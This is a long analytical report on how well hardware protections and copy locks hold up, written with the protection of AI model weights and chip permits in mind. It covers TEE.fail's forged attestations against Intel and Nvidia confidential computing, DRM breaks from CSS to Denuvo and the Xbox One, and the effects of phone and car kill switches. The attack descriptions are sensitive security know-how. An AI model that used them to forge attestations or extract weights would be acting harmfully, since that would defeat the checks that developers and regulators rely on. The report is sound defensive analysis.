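These results don't carry over directly to every AI chip. The large AI processors in data centres keep their fast memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't simply slip a circuit board between the two. But an AI processor works alongside an ordinary Intel or AMD processor. Chuang and colleagues used their forged Intel attestation to run AI work with no protection, while presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. This passed the customer's checks without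 requiring anyone to open an Nvidia chip.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute that TEE.fail works, but both consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so the fault can only be fixed in new chips.

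Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that these products are supposed to address. KU Leuven similarly describes the technology as a shield against the cloud provider itself, which has physical access to its own servers. The companies' technical papers had excluded such attacks, so their case is stronger on what they promised, but Schneier's objection better reflects how people use the products. Some blockchain networks, for example, accept any machine that presents a valid attestation, whoever owns it.

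The exclusion of physical attacks may be tolerable for a customer of a large cloud company, because the machines stand in guarded buildings and an attacker has to get someone inside. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several possible routes to access: a rogue technician, tampering during delivery, or a government that compels it. The protection cannot be relied on for stolen model weights, because the thief controls the building and the manufacturers do not claim that their chips would withstand physical attacks.

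Intel announced in October 2026 that it will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The change will not by itself end laboratory attacks, since TEE.fail and DDRop both worked against TDX.

### Why a forged attestation is worse than an opened machine

Someone who opens one protected server gets whatever it holds. If it is running an AI model, this may include the weights, and one copy is enough. But he first has to reach a server the developer has sent the weights to, which is probably guarded.

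An attacker with a stolen attestation key doesn't have to get past the guards at the developer's data centre. He can buy a server of the right type, take it apart at home and extract its attestation key. With that key, he can make any computer he owns pass as a genuine TEE. If the developer's system sends the weights' decryption key to every machine with a valid attestation, it will send the decryption key to his. He can get the next model's decryption key the same way, as well as those of any other company that relies on the same check.

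Chuang and colleagues forged attestations that passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A manufacturer can cancel a key that it knows has leaked, but if the thief is careful, the manufacturer has no reason to suspect a leak. According to the forum post, the group tested the forgery on a non-production copy of one blockchain service and on another's test network, so it stole nothing in these demonstrations.

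An attack on one machine does more damage when many machines share a secret. All the machines that run the Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, held the same master key, so one compromised machine could expose the whole network's confidential data. Chuang and colleagues showed that they could get the key by attacking one machine, without forging an attestation.

After TEE.fail, some of these networks began to check where a machine is, as well as whether its chip is genuine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that an ordinary attestation proves the chip is genuine but doesn't show its location. It proposes a second signature, from the cloud company, to show that the machine is in one of the company's buildings. A stricter method is to accept only processors on a list of individual chips known to be in safe places. An AI developer could do this fairly easily for its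 own data centres, but it would be much harder for a government that wanted to check chips in an unwilling country.

The connection to the machine needs protection too. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of a protocol that combines attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could trick a customer into verifying a legitimate server and then sending the data to a malicious one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages.

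Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD's server chips derives its attestation keys. *Mior* (2026), another software attack on AMD's system, can read a customer's protected memory or forge valid attestations. A third, *SKYFALL*, leaks protected data, and AMD has entered it in the public register of security flaws. In each case, the attacker controls the server's software, as a thief with his own server would.

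### The attacks that nobody publishes

This record may make tamper-resistant hardware look worse than it is. Researchers advance their careers by breaking devices, and failed attacks are hard to publish. If 20 teams each attacked a different device and five succeeded, readers would probably see five papers about broken devices and none about the 15 that held. The published attacks therefore cannot show what share of designs would fail under attack.

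Researchers also choose targets they can afford. A used server is cheap and survives repeated attempts, while a level 4 module may destroy its keys at the first mistake. No one has published a break of the IBM 4758's enclosure, which could mean that the enclosure is very good or that few people have bought enough modules to find out. The lack of a published break is still the best public evidence that a commercial enclosure can resist skilled outsiders.

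Published results are also biased in the other direction, because criminals and intelligence agencies do not publish their successes. Anderson and Kuhn heard from a reliable source that an American chipmaker had worked out the design of the Clipper chip, a government encryption device with unusually strong physical protection, shortly after its launch but had not announced it.

Selection bias in the published attacks matters less when the question is about one particular product. TEE.fail works against current Intel servers regardless of how many other chips have resisted attack, and a thief needs only one working method. The published attacks are strong evidence against relying on today's server TEEs once a thief has the server, but weak evidence about a purpose-built enclosure that does not exist yet.

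There is little positive evidence for such an enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls tamper-proofing essential for every component of the controls it proposes. Yet Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem. One promising prototype detects intruders by how radio waves bounce around inside a case, but its developers had tested it only against metal probes.

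AMD, which will not defend its server chips against physical attacks, has announced other chips for defence systems, industrial equipment and similar uses that it says will resist such attacks. A second chip full of sensors covers the back of the main chip, which will not start if anyone removes or damages the cover. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reprints the press release of November 2026, which gives no test results. AMD expects to ship the first samples in the second half of 2027, so independent laboratories cannot attack one until then.

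## How long copy protection and software licensing have lasted

Copy protection has a clearer public record than tamper-resistant chips. Companies have sold locked films, games and programs for more than forty years. Many buyers want to break the locks on the copies they take home, and when one succeeds, the others usually hear about it within days. These locks are generally called digital rights management (DRM), meaning technical limits on how buyers can copy or use what they have bought.

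The table gives the year of the first public defeat that mattered in practice, which for some systems is a matter of judgement.

| System | Introduced | Publicly defeated | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software dongles | About 1980 | Product by product | Implementation error: the program could run without the check |
| DVD encryption (CSS) | 1996 | 1999 | Exposed player key and a weak cipher |
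| HDCP, for video cables | 2000 | 2010 | Leaked master key, after warnings of a design flaw in 2001 |
| Windows XP activation | 2001 | 2001 | Leaked corporate licence key, possibly from an insider |
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Hardware flaw: secret code crossed the circuit board unencrypted |
| AACS, for HD DVD and Blu-ray | 2006 | 2006 | Keys exposed in player software |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Implementation error in digital signatures |
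| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 | Hardware flaw |
| Denuvo, for PC games | 2014 | 2014, and repeatedly since | Checks that run on the attacker's own machine |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | Flaw in permanent start-up code |
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 2022 on older software, 2026 on almost all | Software flaws |

Excluding dongles, five of the ten systems were broken in the year they came out or the year after, and two lasted about ten years or more. These are famous systems, not a random sample, so the list would leave out any system that nobody tried to break.

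Attackers mostly looked for poorly hidden keys or checks they could skip, rather than attacking the ciphers. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, similarly trace attacks on circuit boards, including the "modchips" that hobbyists solder into consoles, to implementation errors and poor security architecture.

### Dongles and activation

A dongle is a small piece of hardware that comes with a program. According to lecture slides from the University of Arizona, the program won't run without it. The weak point is the step that checks whether the dongle is present. An attacker who has the program can remove that step or write software that imitates the dongle. Better dongles carry out some of the program's calculations, so removing the check leaves a program that doesn't work.

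Online activation replaced dongles with a check against the vendor's server. Microsoft introduced it for Windows XP in 2001 but did not require large companies to activate every machine. Someone leaked one of these companies' licence keys, and pirated copies that needed no activation were circulating weeks before XP went on sale. Microsoft later refused updates to machines using that key, but the machines kept running. A maker of AI chips that exempted big, trusted customers from renewing their permits would create the same weakness.

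### A key for every player

The designers of the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts DVDs, expected keys to leak and tried to limit the damage. Each disc has its own key and stores about 400 copies of it, each encrypted for a different group of players. A player decrypts the copy meant for its group. If a player key leaks, the licensing body can leave the matching copy off future discs.

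In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew only online released a program that copied DVDs. They needed only an ordinary computer and the key from a software player whose maker had not hidden it properly. Leaving that key off new discs might have contained the damage. But CSS, the DVD encryption system, used keys of only 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible values, and its cipher was weaker than the key length suggests. Within weeks other programmers had calculated many more player keys, and the licensing body could not leave them all off new discs without making those discs unplayable on its customers' machines.

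AACS, the successor for HD DVD and Blu-ray, has 128-bit keys and can cut off a single player:

1. The licensing authority gives each player its own set of device keys.
2. Each disc carries the encrypted film and a block of encrypted entries.
3. The player opens one of the entries with a device key, and the number inside leads it to the key for the film.
4. If a player's device keys leak, the authority puts a new block on later discs, with no entry that those keys can open.
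5. Every other player still finds an entry that it can open.

With one entry for each of a billion players, the block would take up about 17 gigabytes, a third of a large Blu-ray disc. The designers avoided this by arranging the players like the leaves of a tree. In a simplified version, every leaf and branching point has a key, and each player knows the 31 keys on the path from its leaf to the trunk. While no key has leaked, one entry under the trunk's key works for every player. To cut off one player, the authority stops using that player's 31 keys and instead writes 30 entries, one for each branch that splits off along the path, which take up about 480 bytes in total.

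AACS failed within a year, but none of this was at fault. In December 2006 a programmer who called himself muslix64 read film keys from a computer's memory while a software player was using them. He attacked AACS after it triggered falsely, blocking a film he had bought because his monitor lacked an approved connection.

In February 2007 another hobbyist found a key that opened every disc released up to then. The authority announced replacements in April, and the first discs with a new block reached shops in May. By then, people had reportedly recovered the new key from a preview disc.

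Revocation made copying inconvenient, because each new block could stop the copying programs until someone updated them. A company in Antigua sold such updates until 2016. But revocation never affected discs that people already owned. Attackers also learned to publish the keys to films rather than the keys of the player they had cracked, so the authority had to guess which player to revoke. Since all users of a software player shared its keys, revoking it forced every honest user to install an update before watching a new film.

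An AI developer could give each authorised server its own key in the same way. If it discovered a break-in, it could leave that server out when it distributed the next model, but it could not take back the model the server had already decrypted.

### One master key for HDCP

HDCP, developed by Intel, encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Every device has its own 40 secret numbers, which the licensing company calculates only by adding entries from a master table of 40 by 40. Each number therefore gives one simple equation about the table, and 40 suitable devices give 1,600 equations, enough to work out all 1,600 entries. Cryptographers published this weakness in 2001.

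The master table appeared on the internet in September 2010, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Nobody has shown publicly whether someone calculated it or an insider leaked it. Discs carried lists of banned devices, but anyone with the table could make a new, valid identity whenever the old one was banned. In 2011 researchers in Bochum, Germany, intercepted protected video with a circuit board that cost about €200.

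HDCP lasted ten years, but this is weak evidence that it was strong, because pirates could already copy films from the disc and so had hardly any reason to attack it.

### Consoles

The Atari 2600, released in 1977, had no lock and ran any compatible cartridge, according to Prado's *Breaking the console*. Modern consoles run only programs with the manufacturer's digital signature.

Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with a method that needs a fresh random number for each signature, but it reused the same number every time. Two signatures made this way give two equations with two unknowns, one of which is the private key. A group called fail0verflow showed this in December 2010, and people who had worked out the keys could then sign any software they liked. The attackers did not have to break into Sony, because the signatures were in software it had sent to every customer. A company that signs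 permits for AI chips could make the same mistake.

Until April 2010, PlayStation 3 owners could also install Linux. Sony removed that option after a hacker used it to get past some of the console's defences, and owners who kept it lost online play. This gave hobbyists a grievance, in addition to the technical challenge, as a reason to break the console's protection. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* describes a similar effect with the first Xbox. Microsoft used the same protection to block Linux, home-made software and copied games, so three groups of people tried to break it.

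Microsoft did far better with the Xbox One, which had kept pirates out for almost six years when Chen (2019) explained its design in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares securing the console to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory that still opens easily for anyone with the right key. Microsoft designed a custom chip with AMD and assumed that an attacker could alter anything outside it, including the hard drive and even main memory. Intel and AMD, by contrast, treat physical attacks on their server chips as out of scope.

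By early 2018 people were running copied games on PlayStation 4 consoles with older software, so Chen was too generous in saying that the console's copy protection had lasted equally long.

Microsoft also planned for partial defeats. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the company signed each layer of the software separately and tied the layers to changing keys, so that breaking one version would not open the next. The only exception was the first start-up code, which was burned into the chip. Markus Gaasedelen publicly defeated that code in March 2026, more than twelve years after the console went on sale. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called it an impressive feat.

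Gaasedelen made the chip skip instructions by briefly disturbing its power supply twice, and he had to build his own instruments to see what the chip was doing. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, his test campaigns took between 100,000 and several million restarts. Even with the right settings, both disturbances worked together only about once in 10,000 tries. Success gave him control of the whole machine, including its encrypted software, and the technology site TechSpot reports that no update can fix the flaw.

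TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack affects only the original console and is impractical for widespread use. Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, told a security conference that Microsoft had already added protection against this kind of attack to a later model, the Xbox One X. In his slides, he quotes an old rule that a computer is no longer yours if a "bad guy" has unrestricted physical access to it, and adds, "We aspire to do more".

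Anonymous commenters on Hacker News argue that the console's lock lasted twelve years because few people cared enough to attack it, since pirates could turn to the PC and hobbyists could run their own software in an official mode. That probably explains some of the twelve years, though nobody can say how many. But Gaasedelen's effort shows that the lock was hard to break even for someone who did care. Twelve years is also longer than today's AI models are likely to stay valuable.

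Sony's PlayStation 5 has fared worse. In September 2026 hackers released an exploit that works on almost every version of its system software, but not the one Sony had issued a couple of weeks earlier. The exploit takes less than a minute and lets the console run games released that month, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026).

Some recent attackers have used AI. Someone using OpenAI's coding agent Codex reportedly jailbroke Nintendo's Switch 2 in October 2026, 16 months after its launch. Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, adds that limitations remain. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, attributes the wider surge in altered games and unlocked consoles to AI tools. He also points to a motive, since Sony had just announced that it would stop making discs for new games.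 Almost all the durations in the table come from human attackers working without such tools, so they may overestimate how long a lock that goes on sale now will last.

### Denuvo

Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by Irdeto, sells copy protection for PC games. The software builds checks into the game's code, ties each installation to a fingerprint of the buyer's computer and sometimes contacts a server. Publishers mainly want the protection to last through the first weeks of sales. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* gives enough dates to follow the contest between Denuvo and the people who crack it.

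| Period | How long protected games held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| From 2016 | About a year and a half with little success for attackers |
| 2017 | Often less than a day |
| From 2018 | Weeks or months, until a full defeat in 2019 |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games held; others fell well after release |
| Early 2026 | Hours, for some major games |

Denuvo held up well from 2020 largely because few people were trying to crack it, apparently only two. In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a different approach and explained how it worked. It uses a layer of software underneath Windows to give Denuvo's checks false answers, and leaves most of the game's code unchanged. This was a class break, and other people soon applied it to one game after another.

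By April 2026 a piracy forum was reporting that attackers had cracked or bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. Attackers got past the protection on one game two days before its official launch. Irdeto promised stronger versions of Denuvo. To use the bypass, players have to turn off some of the Windows protections against malicious software.

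Meanwhile, an anonymous cracker known as voices38 kept removing the checks from the games themselves, which leaves Windows's protections intact. In September he released five cracked games in one day.

### Section 1201

Denuvo then sued an unknown defendant, voices38, in a case covering 26 games. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal to bypass the technical measures that restrict access to copyrighted works, or to supply other people with tools for doing so. Anyone harmed by the bypass can sue, so Denuvo can bring a case even though it does not own the games, as Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. As of October, Denuvo was still trying to identify voices38, according to Wilson in *Denuvo seeks to unmask ‘voices38’ in ongoing DRM‑cracking lawsuit*.

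The suit has already had some effect. DenuvOwO, a separate group that had released bypasses for more than 60 games, disbanded within two weeks. But *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that another group, RUNE, has also learned to defeat Denuvo, and a forum user suspected that DenuvOwO's releases contained the code others would need to continue its work.

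Earlier cases ended similarly. In 2000 an American court barred a hacker magazine from publishing the DVD-copying program, but the program stayed easy to find. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice.

The law has also discouraged people who look for flaws in order to report them. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had broken HDCP but would not publish the details, for fear of liability in the United States. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and some now cover security research. Section 1201 may be of little use to AI developers, because it protects only locks on copyrighted works, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify as copyrighted works. It also would not deter a foreign intelligence service.

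### What paying customers put up with

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed software on Windows computers to limit copying. The software used rootkit methods to conceal itself from the computer's owner, and virus writers soon used it to hide their own files. Sony BMG's first removal tool created another security hole. The company recalled the discs and settled lawsuits. The copy protection also worked poorly, because the music had to be left unencrypted for the discs to play in ordinary CD players.

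In August 2007, Microsoft staff mistakenly loaded unfinished code onto the servers that check whether a copy of Windows is legitimate. For about 19 hours the servers rejected legitimate copies, and some copies of Windows Vista switched off features. Microsoft counted fewer than 12,000 affected computers. It had designed the system to treat every copy as genuine if the servers went down, but that did not help because the servers were still running but returning wrong results. A permit server for AI chips would need protection against this kind of fault as well as against a lost connection.

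Customers can also lose purchases when a company stops supporting them. In 2008 Microsoft announced that it would close the licence servers for its MSN Music shop, which would have stopped buyers from moving their songs to a new computer. After customers complained, it kept the servers running until 2011. When it closed its e-book shop in 2019, the books stopped working and it refunded the buyers. Adobe did better in 2013, when it shut down the activation server for an old version of its design software and gave customers a version that needed no activation.

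Copy protection can fail paying customers when the hardware it depends on changes. Playing the newest type of Blu-ray disc on a PC required SGX, Intel's older trusted execution environment. Intel dropped SGX from its new PC chips in 2021, so people who bought a new computer could no longer play discs they owned on it. People who buy games protected by Denuvo complain of limited activations and slower games, though the company denies that its software affects performance. People who download a cracked copy don't face the activation limits.

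### The film or the machine

Locks on consoles have an advantage over locks on films because every owner has to defeat his own. Barr thinks the vast majority of players lack the time or patience to do so. Manufacturers can also keep repairing a console's software. Most new PlayStation 5 games require a recent version of it, so an owner who wants to keep his console unlocked has to hold back updates and hope that attackers find a way to run the next game. A film's lock stops mattering once one person has made a copy. Chips that need permits share the console's advantages, but stolen model weights can be copied like a film.

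It is hard to predict how long copy protection or software licensing will last. AACS had much sounder cryptography than DVD encryption, yet it lasted less than a year, while DVD encryption lasted three years. A three-year delay would probably protect most of an AI model's value, but a delay of a few months might not.

A console's advantage also depends on where the flaw is. The first Nintendo Switch used an Nvidia processor with a flaw in its permanent start-up code, which hackers made public in April 2018, 13 months after the console's launch. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles, and it had already sold more than 15 million.

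## Statistical studies of what locks gained and cost

A company that buys a lock cares more about what the lock earns or saves while it works than about how long it lasts. Economists have estimated this for games and music, and police forces and criminologists have counted thefts of phones and cars before and after manufacturers fitted locks. The results vary widely, mostly because thieves could still do more with some locked goods than with others.

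### Twelve weeks of Denuvo

Denuvo suits a statistical study because attackers have defeated it within days on some games and only after months on others. The economist William Volckmann, of the University of North Carolina, used these differences to estimate how much revenue a crack costs a game. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He used the games still uncracked in a given week to estimate what the cracked ones would otherwise have earned.

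According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, the researcher used the number of new Steam reviews and the average number of players as a substitute for sales figures, which publishers keep private. He included only single-player games.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports an estimate that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20 per cent less in total than it would have with Denuvo intact. The estimated loss falls to about 5 per cent if the crack comes after six weeks, and to almost nothing after twelve. heise's *Games* reports that cracked games earned 15 per cent less on average than comparable uncracked ones during the first twelve weeks, and that the median shortfall was 20 per cent.

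A later crack causes a smaller loss because games sell mostly when they are new. If a crack always reduced the remaining sales by the same proportion, Volckmann's figures would mean that only a quarter of a game's revenue was still to come after six weeks.

This is why a lock that lasts only twelve weeks can be worth buying. Suppose a game would earn $50 million uncracked, and that without Denuvo people would copy it from the first day, losing the publisher as much revenue as a crack in the release week would. A lock that holds for six weeks then saves the publisher $7.5 million, and one that holds for twelve saves the full $10 million. Holding for ten years would save hardly any more. If Denuvo cost $1 million and either held for twelve weeks or failed at once, it would be worth buying on average as long as it held more than one time in ten.

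Volckmann sees little reason to keep Denuvo beyond three months, since it can have technical side effects and many players dislike it. His comparison can't show how many sales publishers lose because of that dislike, since every game in it had Denuvo at the start. RSM's *Studie* mentions research at the Rotterdam School of Management that suggested games with Denuvo get worse ratings than those without it. A publisher would have to subtract Denuvo's fee and any revenue lost this way from the $10 million.

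The estimates also assume that cracked games would have sold like the others had they not been cracked. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked quickly, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* adds that he found no other telltale sign. This makes the comparison fairer, but ratings may not capture excitement before a release. If attackers targeted the most wanted games first, those games would have sold unusually well without a crack, and the true loss would be larger than he estimated. With only 86 games, each weekly figure is also based on few cracks.

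The data end in 2022, about three years before attackers published the bypass that has since defeated the locks on some major releases within hours. By these estimates, a lock that fails that fast saves almost nothing. However, the bypass requires users to weaken Windows's defences, which may deter some people who would have used an ordinary crack.

### Music without locks

Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, found that digital sales rose by 10 per cent when record companies stopped locking their downloads. Most published research finds that piracy reduces legal sales, so one might have expected a fall.

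The four major record labels dropped DRM from their whole catalogues at different times, so for a while some sold unlocked music while others still sold locked music. Suppose a label's digital sales rose by 25 per cent after it removed the locks, while sales at a label that kept them rose by 15 per cent over the same months. The growth that both labels shared probably came from something else, such as more people buying music online, so removing the locks would account for about 10 percentage points. According to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*, Zhang made this kind of comparison using monthly sales from January 1992 to June 2012 for 5,864 albums by 634 artists.

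Sales of lower-selling albums rose by about 30 per cent, while sales of top sellers did not rise. TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?*, which covers an earlier version of the study, reports a 41 per cent rise for older albums with sales below 25,000 copies. It also says the overall result held after Zhang controlled for release date, genre and season. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, later published in *Management Science*, gives the same 10 per cent estimate.

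Only four companies decided to remove the lock, so the sample is effectively smaller than its thousands of albums suggest. Each company also chose its own timing, perhaps when it expected to benefit. Other things sometimes changed along with the lock. EMI, the first of the four, initially sold its unlocked songs in Apple's shop with better sound and at a higher price.

Even so, there are good reasons for the music and games industries to differ. The labels were already selling the same albums on unencrypted CDs, so anyone who wanted to share a song could copy it from a disc. Locks on downloads therefore kept almost no music from people who didn't pay, and they inconvenienced paying customers. A new PC game with Denuvo, however, usually had no unlocked edition to copy.

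The studies also compare different things. Volckmann's buyers had Denuvo on their computers whether or not the game had been cracked, so he measured only the harm from piracy. Zhang compared locked music with unlocked music, so the result combines any harm from extra copying with the benefit to buyers of being able to play their songs on any device. Unlocking may also have helped little-known albums because people who share an obscure band's songs advertise the band, publicity that a famous band doesn't need.

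An AI developer that locked its weights in one place but left a usable copy elsewhere would be in the same position as the record labels, because a thief would take the usable copy while authorised users would still have to deal with the lock.

### Phones

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. Once an owner turns it on, nobody can reactivate the phone without the owner's Apple ID and password. A thief can avoid a remote command by keeping the phone offline, but anyone who later wipes the phone still needs the password to set it up again. Samsung and Google added similar features in 2014.

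Minnesota and California made anti-theft features compulsory on smartphones from July 2015. Minnesota's law was weak, since phones only had to come with anti-theft software or be able to download it, according to MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014). It also banned shops from paying cash for used phones, according to Security Magazine's *Minnesota Enacts Nation's First Law Requiring Smartphone Kill Switch* (2014). California required manufacturers to turn the feature on by default, Fortune (2014) reported. Thieves had known that many owners never turned it on.

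In February 2015, before either law took effect, officials in three cities announced large falls in theft. AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) gives the figures.

| City | All phones | iPhones |
|---|---|---|
| London, reported thefts | Down 40% | Not given |
| San Francisco, robberies | Down 27% | Down 40% |
| New York, robberies | Down 16% | Down 25% |

The larger falls for iPhones are what one would expect if the lock worked. The laws can't have caused them directly, although manufacturers may have acted because they expected the laws. Apple made the lock a default only in September 2014, according to PYMNTS, so for most of this period it protected only phones whose owners had turned it on.

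Some thieves changed targets. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) quotes New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, as saying that robberies of Apple products had fallen by 19 per cent in New York City and 38 per cent in San Francisco, while thefts of Samsung products had risen. Schneiderman took this as proof that the switch worked, and it may be, but the public gained nothing overall when a thief stole a Samsung phone instead of an iPhone.

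The *Wall Street Journal* compared iPhone thefts in four American cities before and after the lock was launched. In the first six months, thefts fell in three of the cities but rose by 32 per cent in Seattle, according to Priezkalns's *Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Is No Cure for Crime*. Almost two years after the launch, thefts were still well down in San Francisco and Oakland but had returned to about their original number in Austin and Seattle, according to DeGrasse's *Does the kill switch work?*. The same lock was available in all four cities, so local conditions must have mattered too.

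Policing and general trends in crime also influenced phone theft. The Greater London Authority credited police operations against phone gangs as well as the lock. San Francisco reported a further fall in phone theft for 2016, but larceny of all kinds also fell by 8 per cent that year, according to MacSurfer.

Measuring from 2013 also makes the kill switch look more effective. *Consumer Reports* estimated that phone thefts in the United States rose from 1.6 million in 2012 to 3.1 million in 2013. According to FindLaw, it estimated that a million fewer people were victims in 2014, a fall of over 30 per cent. That was still about half a million more victims than in 2012. Thefts often fall after an unusually high year, even without a new lock. The officials who announced the city figures had been campaigning for the switches since 2013.

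No academic study appears to have separated the effect of phone kill switches from all of this. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, knew of no evaluation of how earlier anti-theft measures for phones had affected crime, and warned that thieves might get round the new ones as they had got round blacklists, which block stolen phones from mobile networks by serial number. An international blacklist had existed since 1996, but by 2012 only eight countries had all their networks connected to it, and the main destinations for stolen phones took little or no part. People also reprogrammed phones with new serial numbers. By one estimate, 5 to 8 per cent of the phones in use in Britain had been altered this way.

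Activation Lock is better designed than the blacklist, because it still works on phones taken to countries that ignore the blacklist. A chip that checks its own permit would have the same advantage over a register of smuggled chips.

### Joyriders and professionals

The best evidence that a lock can reduce theft comes from cars. An engine immobiliser keeps a car from starting unless a small transmitter in the key sends the right code. In an analysis of 141,385 thefts, Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, found that thefts of American models with factory-fitted immobilisers fell by 80 per cent relative to a matched group of models without them. If thieves switched to the unprotected models, this comparison would exaggerate the benefit to the public, because the extra thefts of those models would widen the gap between the two groups.

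A Dutch study by van Ours and Vollaard attributed at least 60 per cent of the fall in Dutch car theft to immobilisers, or 40 per cent after allowing for thieves who switched to other cars. Farrell considers this too low, because the study covered years when many cars were still easy to steal. British government researchers had credited immobilisers with about half the decline in Britain, while Farrell credits them with practically all of it. The estimates vary, but 15 of the 16 studies in one international review found that immobilisers worked.

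The locks deterred some thieves more than others. In Britain, theft for joyriding and transport almost disappeared, but theft for resale or parts did not. Farrell and Tilley (2026) explain in *Crime opportunity theory* that young amateurs gave up more readily than experienced thieves, although professional theft also fell a long way. Professional theft has recently risen again, probably because thieves found weaknesses in the electronics of newer cars.

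### London after a decade of locks

Thieves took more than 51,000 smartphones in London in 2013. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, when such locks had been standard for years. The two counts may not cover the same offences, there was more to steal in 2024, and theft might have been higher without the lock. But the halving of thefts that London's mayor celebrated in 2015 clearly didn't last.

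A locked phone still has a screen, a camera and other parts that repair shops will buy. Middlemen in London unlock phones or break them up, and gangs smuggle others abroad. The current mayor, Sadiq Khan, puts the trade at £50 million a year. Dividing that by the number of offences gives roughly £600 to £700 per phone, which is a crude figure but far above scrap value. Some thieves get the full value by posing as a trusted organisation, or making threats, until the owner hands over the password.

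Offences fell to 71,867 in 2025 and were 19 per cent lower in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Early in 2026, Apple tightened its security worldwide after more than two years of talks with the London police. Apple and the police also share data on whether stolen phones reconnect to a network, which the police consider a significant reason for an 18 per cent fall in iPhone theft, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026).

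But the decline began in 2025, before Apple's change. *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the police had meanwhile broken up a gang they held responsible for 40 per cent of the offences, and that they arrested more than 700 people in September 2026 alone. The totals don't show how much of the fall was due to the lock. Despite the "four-year low", August 2026 still had about 20 per cent more offences than August 2022.

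### What the thief could still use

| | PC games | Music downloads | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value left while the lock held | Almost none | Nearly all, from CDs and file sharing | Parts, and the chance of getting the password |
| How fast the value fell | Mostly gone in twelve weeks | Slowly; older albums kept selling | Over several years |
| Who gave up | Enough would-be copiers to supply up to a fifth of revenue | Few, if any | Some thieves, often for another brand and not for good |

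Denuvo had the easiest task of the three, since it had to withhold a product completely but only for a short time. Encrypted model weights, like a game, can be withheld completely, because they are worthless without the key. A locked AI chip is more like a phone, since it might still be worth buying for its components or for the chance that somebody will unlock it later.

The twelve-week figure doesn't apply to AI. Volckmann measured how long a game keeps earning money, but a model's commercial value and its danger can fade at different speeds. A model that helps with cyberattacks may lose its paying customers as soon as a better one appears, yet it can still help attack any flaw that nobody has fixed.

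All these studies also measure the behaviour of ordinary people. The locks made a crime less convenient for thousands of players, street thieves and joyriders, most of whom could easily do something else. If a lock deters 80 per cent of car thieves, it prevents roughly 80 per cent of their thefts. The same rate of deterrence protects a secret much less well, because the secret needs to leak only once. Suppose five foreign intelligence services could each steal and unlock a particular model, and the lock has an independent 80 per cent chance of deterring each one. The probability that none of them tries is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Even 80 per cent is probably too high for an intelligence service, which has more in common with a professional car thief than with a joyrider.

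## Case reports of remote disabling

Reports of individual incidents sometimes show who decided to lock a particular device, whether the command arrived, or what the thief did next, which theft figures for phones and cars can't show. However, many of these reports rely on a single witness or on a company defending itself.

### Harvesters in Chechnya

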